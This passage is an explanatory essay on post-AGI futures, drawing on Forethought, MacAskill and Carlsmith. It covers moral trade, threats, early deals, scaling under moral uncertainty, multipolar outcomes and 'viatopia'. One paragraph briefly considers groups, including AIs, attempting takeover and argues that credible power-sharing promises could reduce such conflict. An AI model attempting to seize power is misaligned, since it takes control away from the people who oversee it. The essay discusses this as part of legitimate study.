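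Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both their views. Suppose hedonists, who want bliss, and objective list theorists, who mainly want wisdom, each own 50 of 100 units of resources. If each group uses its own share, it gets 50 units' worth of what it values. If they instead use all 100 units to create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these beings 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, each gets 80 units' worth.

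Forethought expects advanced AI to make such deals easier by finding bargains that nobody had noticed and by enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other. A minority that cares about digital minds could then compensate everyone else for treating those minds well, as long as the others have to give up little to do so.

### When trade fails

Trade achieves much less when both sides want every galaxy but for different uses. Two groups of hedonists who each value only their own exact kind of bliss have almost nothing to offer each other. People whose views seem similar may have the least to trade. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, either of them may gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

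If the correct view is linear, so that twice the resources allow twice the value, its success will therefore depend mainly on how much its supporters own before they trade. Few people today want whole galaxies, and altruists are unusually common among those who do. But many other people may come to want them as they grow richer and reflect more. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would then make up 1 per cent of the people competing for the galaxies, and they may not agree with one another.

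Alice can also get resources from Bob through threats rather than trade. If Bob cares about animals and she doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Bob loses resources if he gives in, and animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they may be unwilling to make threats themselves.

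The damage depends on how the correct view combines good and bad things. Forethought gives these verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming that some people hold the correct view and act on it:

| The correct view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a limit, which applies after subtracting bads from goods | Likely, unless bads weigh heavily | Likely |
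| Value has a limit, which applies to goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no upper limit | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with others | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with others |

The "likely" in the second row seems too generous. On that view, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to stop a future from being mostly great, and bad things can happen without a threat. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats closely. Little public research exists, partly because learning about threats might encourage people to make them. Laws against threats would help, but groups with very different values might not agree on them or keep to them.

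People also need the freedom to make deals. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them has the correct view. A majority could ban the goods that a minority values most, or an early decision could settle who owns the galaxies before anyone has thought about how to use them. Timing also matters because many people would be happy to accept a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others while they are still fairly poor, but may want galaxies themselves once they are very rich.

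Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals work only while the outcome is uncertain. It imagines that the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth

½ ln(10,000) + ½ ln(1) = ln(100),

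the same as a guarantee of 100 units. An equal split would give each country about 5,000. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree to this.

Individuals could make similar deals about ethics. Suppose Ava would be much more motivated to do good if she learned that there are objective moral facts, while Ben's motivation doesn't depend on this. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if a trusted AI judge concludes that such facts exist, and that she will pay him if it concludes they don't. Ava would then have more money if she turns out to be more motivated to do good with it.

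People who make early deals may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. Forethought suggests safeguards such as a cap, perhaps 10 per cent, on the share of future resources that anyone may stake. It thinks deals between great powers could be the most valuable but would be the hardest to achieve.

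### From under 1 per cent to between 5 and 10

MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe The Future* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is less than 1 per cent of what it might be. Some of these arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise his estimate to nearly 10 per cent. After analysing them further, he lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. Forethought later explained that these are percentages of the value of a best feasible future.

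The estimate is a judgement about many uncertain arguments. It is also an average, so a figure of 7 per cent could mean a 7 per cent chance of a best feasible future and almost no value otherwise, or that every likely future achieves about 7 per cent of the value of a best feasible one.

*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* notes that raising the figure from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk that humanity doesn't survive. This follows if the chance of survival is 80 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1. The comparison doesn't show which would be easier.

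### Many powers, none of which shares your values

We can trade only if we have something to offer. Carlsmith considers a future controlled by many agents with different values, none of whom shares ours. If one makes paperclips, another makes staples and a third makes thumbtacks, the result is no better for us than a universe of paperclips, even though many people feel that many agents would be safer than a single ruler. If the agents gain by trading, they could even end up pursuing one compromise set of values. Yudkowsky has suggested that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, but Carlsmith thinks this prediction needs evidence of its own.

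He looks for reasons why having many agents might still help. Rivals might stop one another from pushing to extremes, so that each gets most of what it wants rather than nearly all of it, but he can't think of a convincing example. Agents living side by side might also create something healthier than any of them would alone. He thinks this deserves more attention, but he doesn't see why the result would be good by the standards of someone with no power.

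The budget example suggests one way a shared future could be good by your values even if nobody else holds them. Suppose you value a future at √(hv), where h is happiness and v is variety. An agent that wants only happiness would create a future you consider worthless, and so would an agent that wants only variety. But if each controls half of the 100 units, h and v are both 50, and the future is worth 50 to you, which is the most it could be. Together, the agents produce both things you want, though neither shares your values. This works only if the happiness and the variety combine. If half the universe is happy but monotonous and the other half is varied but joyless, you may think both halves are worthless.

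Competition could also spoil things that every competitor values. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* calls a world of many rival AIs "AI polytheism" and discusses how human values might survive in it. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, OscarD worries that several lasting powers would bring war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give it the aim of doing good. That would avoid a race, but if the countries got its values wrong, the whole future would be at risk.

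Sharing power can also give rivals less reason to seize everything. Suppose a group values a future it controls at 1 and a failed attempt to take over at 0. If it expects nothing of value under its rivals, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If its rivals credibly promise it half of everything, it should try only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If trade would give it 95 per cent of what it wants, its chance would have to be above 95 per cent. Carlsmith thinks credible promises to share power could reduce conflict between humans and AIs in this way.

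### One person who is unsure

A single person can also be torn between moral views. Forethought imagines someone who gives equal credence to three kinds of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on how good or bad a future can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

The person has to choose between two options. The safe option has a 5 per cent chance of eutopia, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we treat eutopia as a best feasible future and dystopia as the worst feasible one, the three views give these values:

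| | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

The obvious approach is to average across the views. Common-sense utopia then has a value of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so it is roughly as good as a 53 per cent chance of a best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The safe option averages 0.53 and the ambitious option −333, so the ambitious option seems far worse than extinction.

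But these averages assume that the distance between extinction and a best feasible future is the same on all three views. The views themselves don't require this, because each one specifies only how its own differences in value compare with each other, not how they compare with another view's. We could instead assume that the distance between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on all three, by dividing the columns by 2, 2 and 10,001 before averaging.

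Forethought also compares the views in pairs. The first and third views seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst future should be −10,000 on both, which means multiplying the first column by 10,000. The second and third seem to agree about good futures, so their columns stay as they are. The rankings then come out as follows:

| What the views have in common | Safe option | Ambitious option |
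|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Agreement between pairs of views | 167 | 1,667 |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. The safe option scores higher in the first row and the ambitious option scores higher in the other two, although the person's credences are the same in all three. Another method scales the views so that each one's values have the same spread across possible futures. On Forethought's assumptions, this makes the safe option only slightly more attractive than the ambitious one.

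Forethought rejects the scale in the first row because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view without limits, this made the best feasible future vastly better. The scale still sets that future at 1, so on that view the value it assigns to anything of familiar size falls to less than a billionth of what it was. It would be strange if the view counted for almost nothing in everyday choices because the universe turned out to be large.

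The pairwise method has the opposite problem, since it lets one view dominate. The ambitious option wins once the person gives more than about 8 per cent of their credence to the view without limits, if they split the rest equally between the other two views. Forethought thinks the most plausible methods give the view without limits extra weight in choices between good futures, but it draws no strong conclusion.

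Sometimes the person can avoid choosing a scale. If a view can be satisfied with few resources, they can set those aside for it and leave the rest for more demanding views, much as the majority and the utilitarians divided the galaxies. This doesn't help them choose between the safe and ambitious options, because there would be no resources to divide if civilisation went extinct.

### Aiming for a good place to choose from

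People who can't settle these questions could try to keep their options open. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society that is still short of a near-best future but well placed to reach one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still see that a good education will help. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50 per cent of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He estimates that our current prospects are at 5 to 10 per cent, so they would need to improve five- to tenfold.

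MacAskill prefers aiming for a viatopia to designing an ideal society, because past utopias often look dystopian to later generations. He also prefers it to solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many large problems arrive together. A viatopia would probably have plenty of wealth and knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways to trade and avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and help better arguments win.

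The idea grew out of the "long reflection", a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of it. Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, objects that many small local choices normally add up to irreversible change within decades. He argues that preventing this for centuries would require much closer control of people's lives than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would.

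*For A Deep Reflection* replies that nobody needs to freeze progress for a thousand years, since AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some people now expect reflection to take only weeks or months. He thinks they are confusing learning, which AI can speed up, with changes in what people value, which take ordinary human time. If he is right, a short reflection could produce excellent advice before people are ready to want what it recommends.

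David Mathers, one of MacAskill's readers, asked why we should be better at describing viatopia than utopia. The comparison with education partly answers this, since we can often tell that something is useful for many purposes without knowing which purpose is best. But Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power, which suggests that even a list of useful conditions can leave out something important. Another reader, Simon, asked when viatopianism would differ in practice from solving problems one by one, since both favour wealth and safety. The two might differ over a quick gain that would permanently close off other futures.

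Wei Dai doubts that better arguments can win if people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability and philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and that AI may not improve this enough. In his view, solving the problem might take a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, and it would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept. charbel raphael adds that shared values usually come from history, not design, and recommends combining viatopia with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems.

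The 50 per cent threshold is also a problem if people never converge. Suppose that three groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, and each considers the others' purposes worthless. Their shares of the galaxies can't add up to more than 100 per cent, and neither can their expected shares. So at most one group can expect more than half of what it wants, and no society can be a viatopia by all three groups' standards. They could still agree to avoid war and extinction, but they couldn't all regard the result as on track for a near-best future.

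A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. This would protect people from committing everything to a mistake. But if the utilitarians used up a galaxy on bliss, it would no longer be available for anything else, so a society that insisted on keeping every option open could never let them do this.
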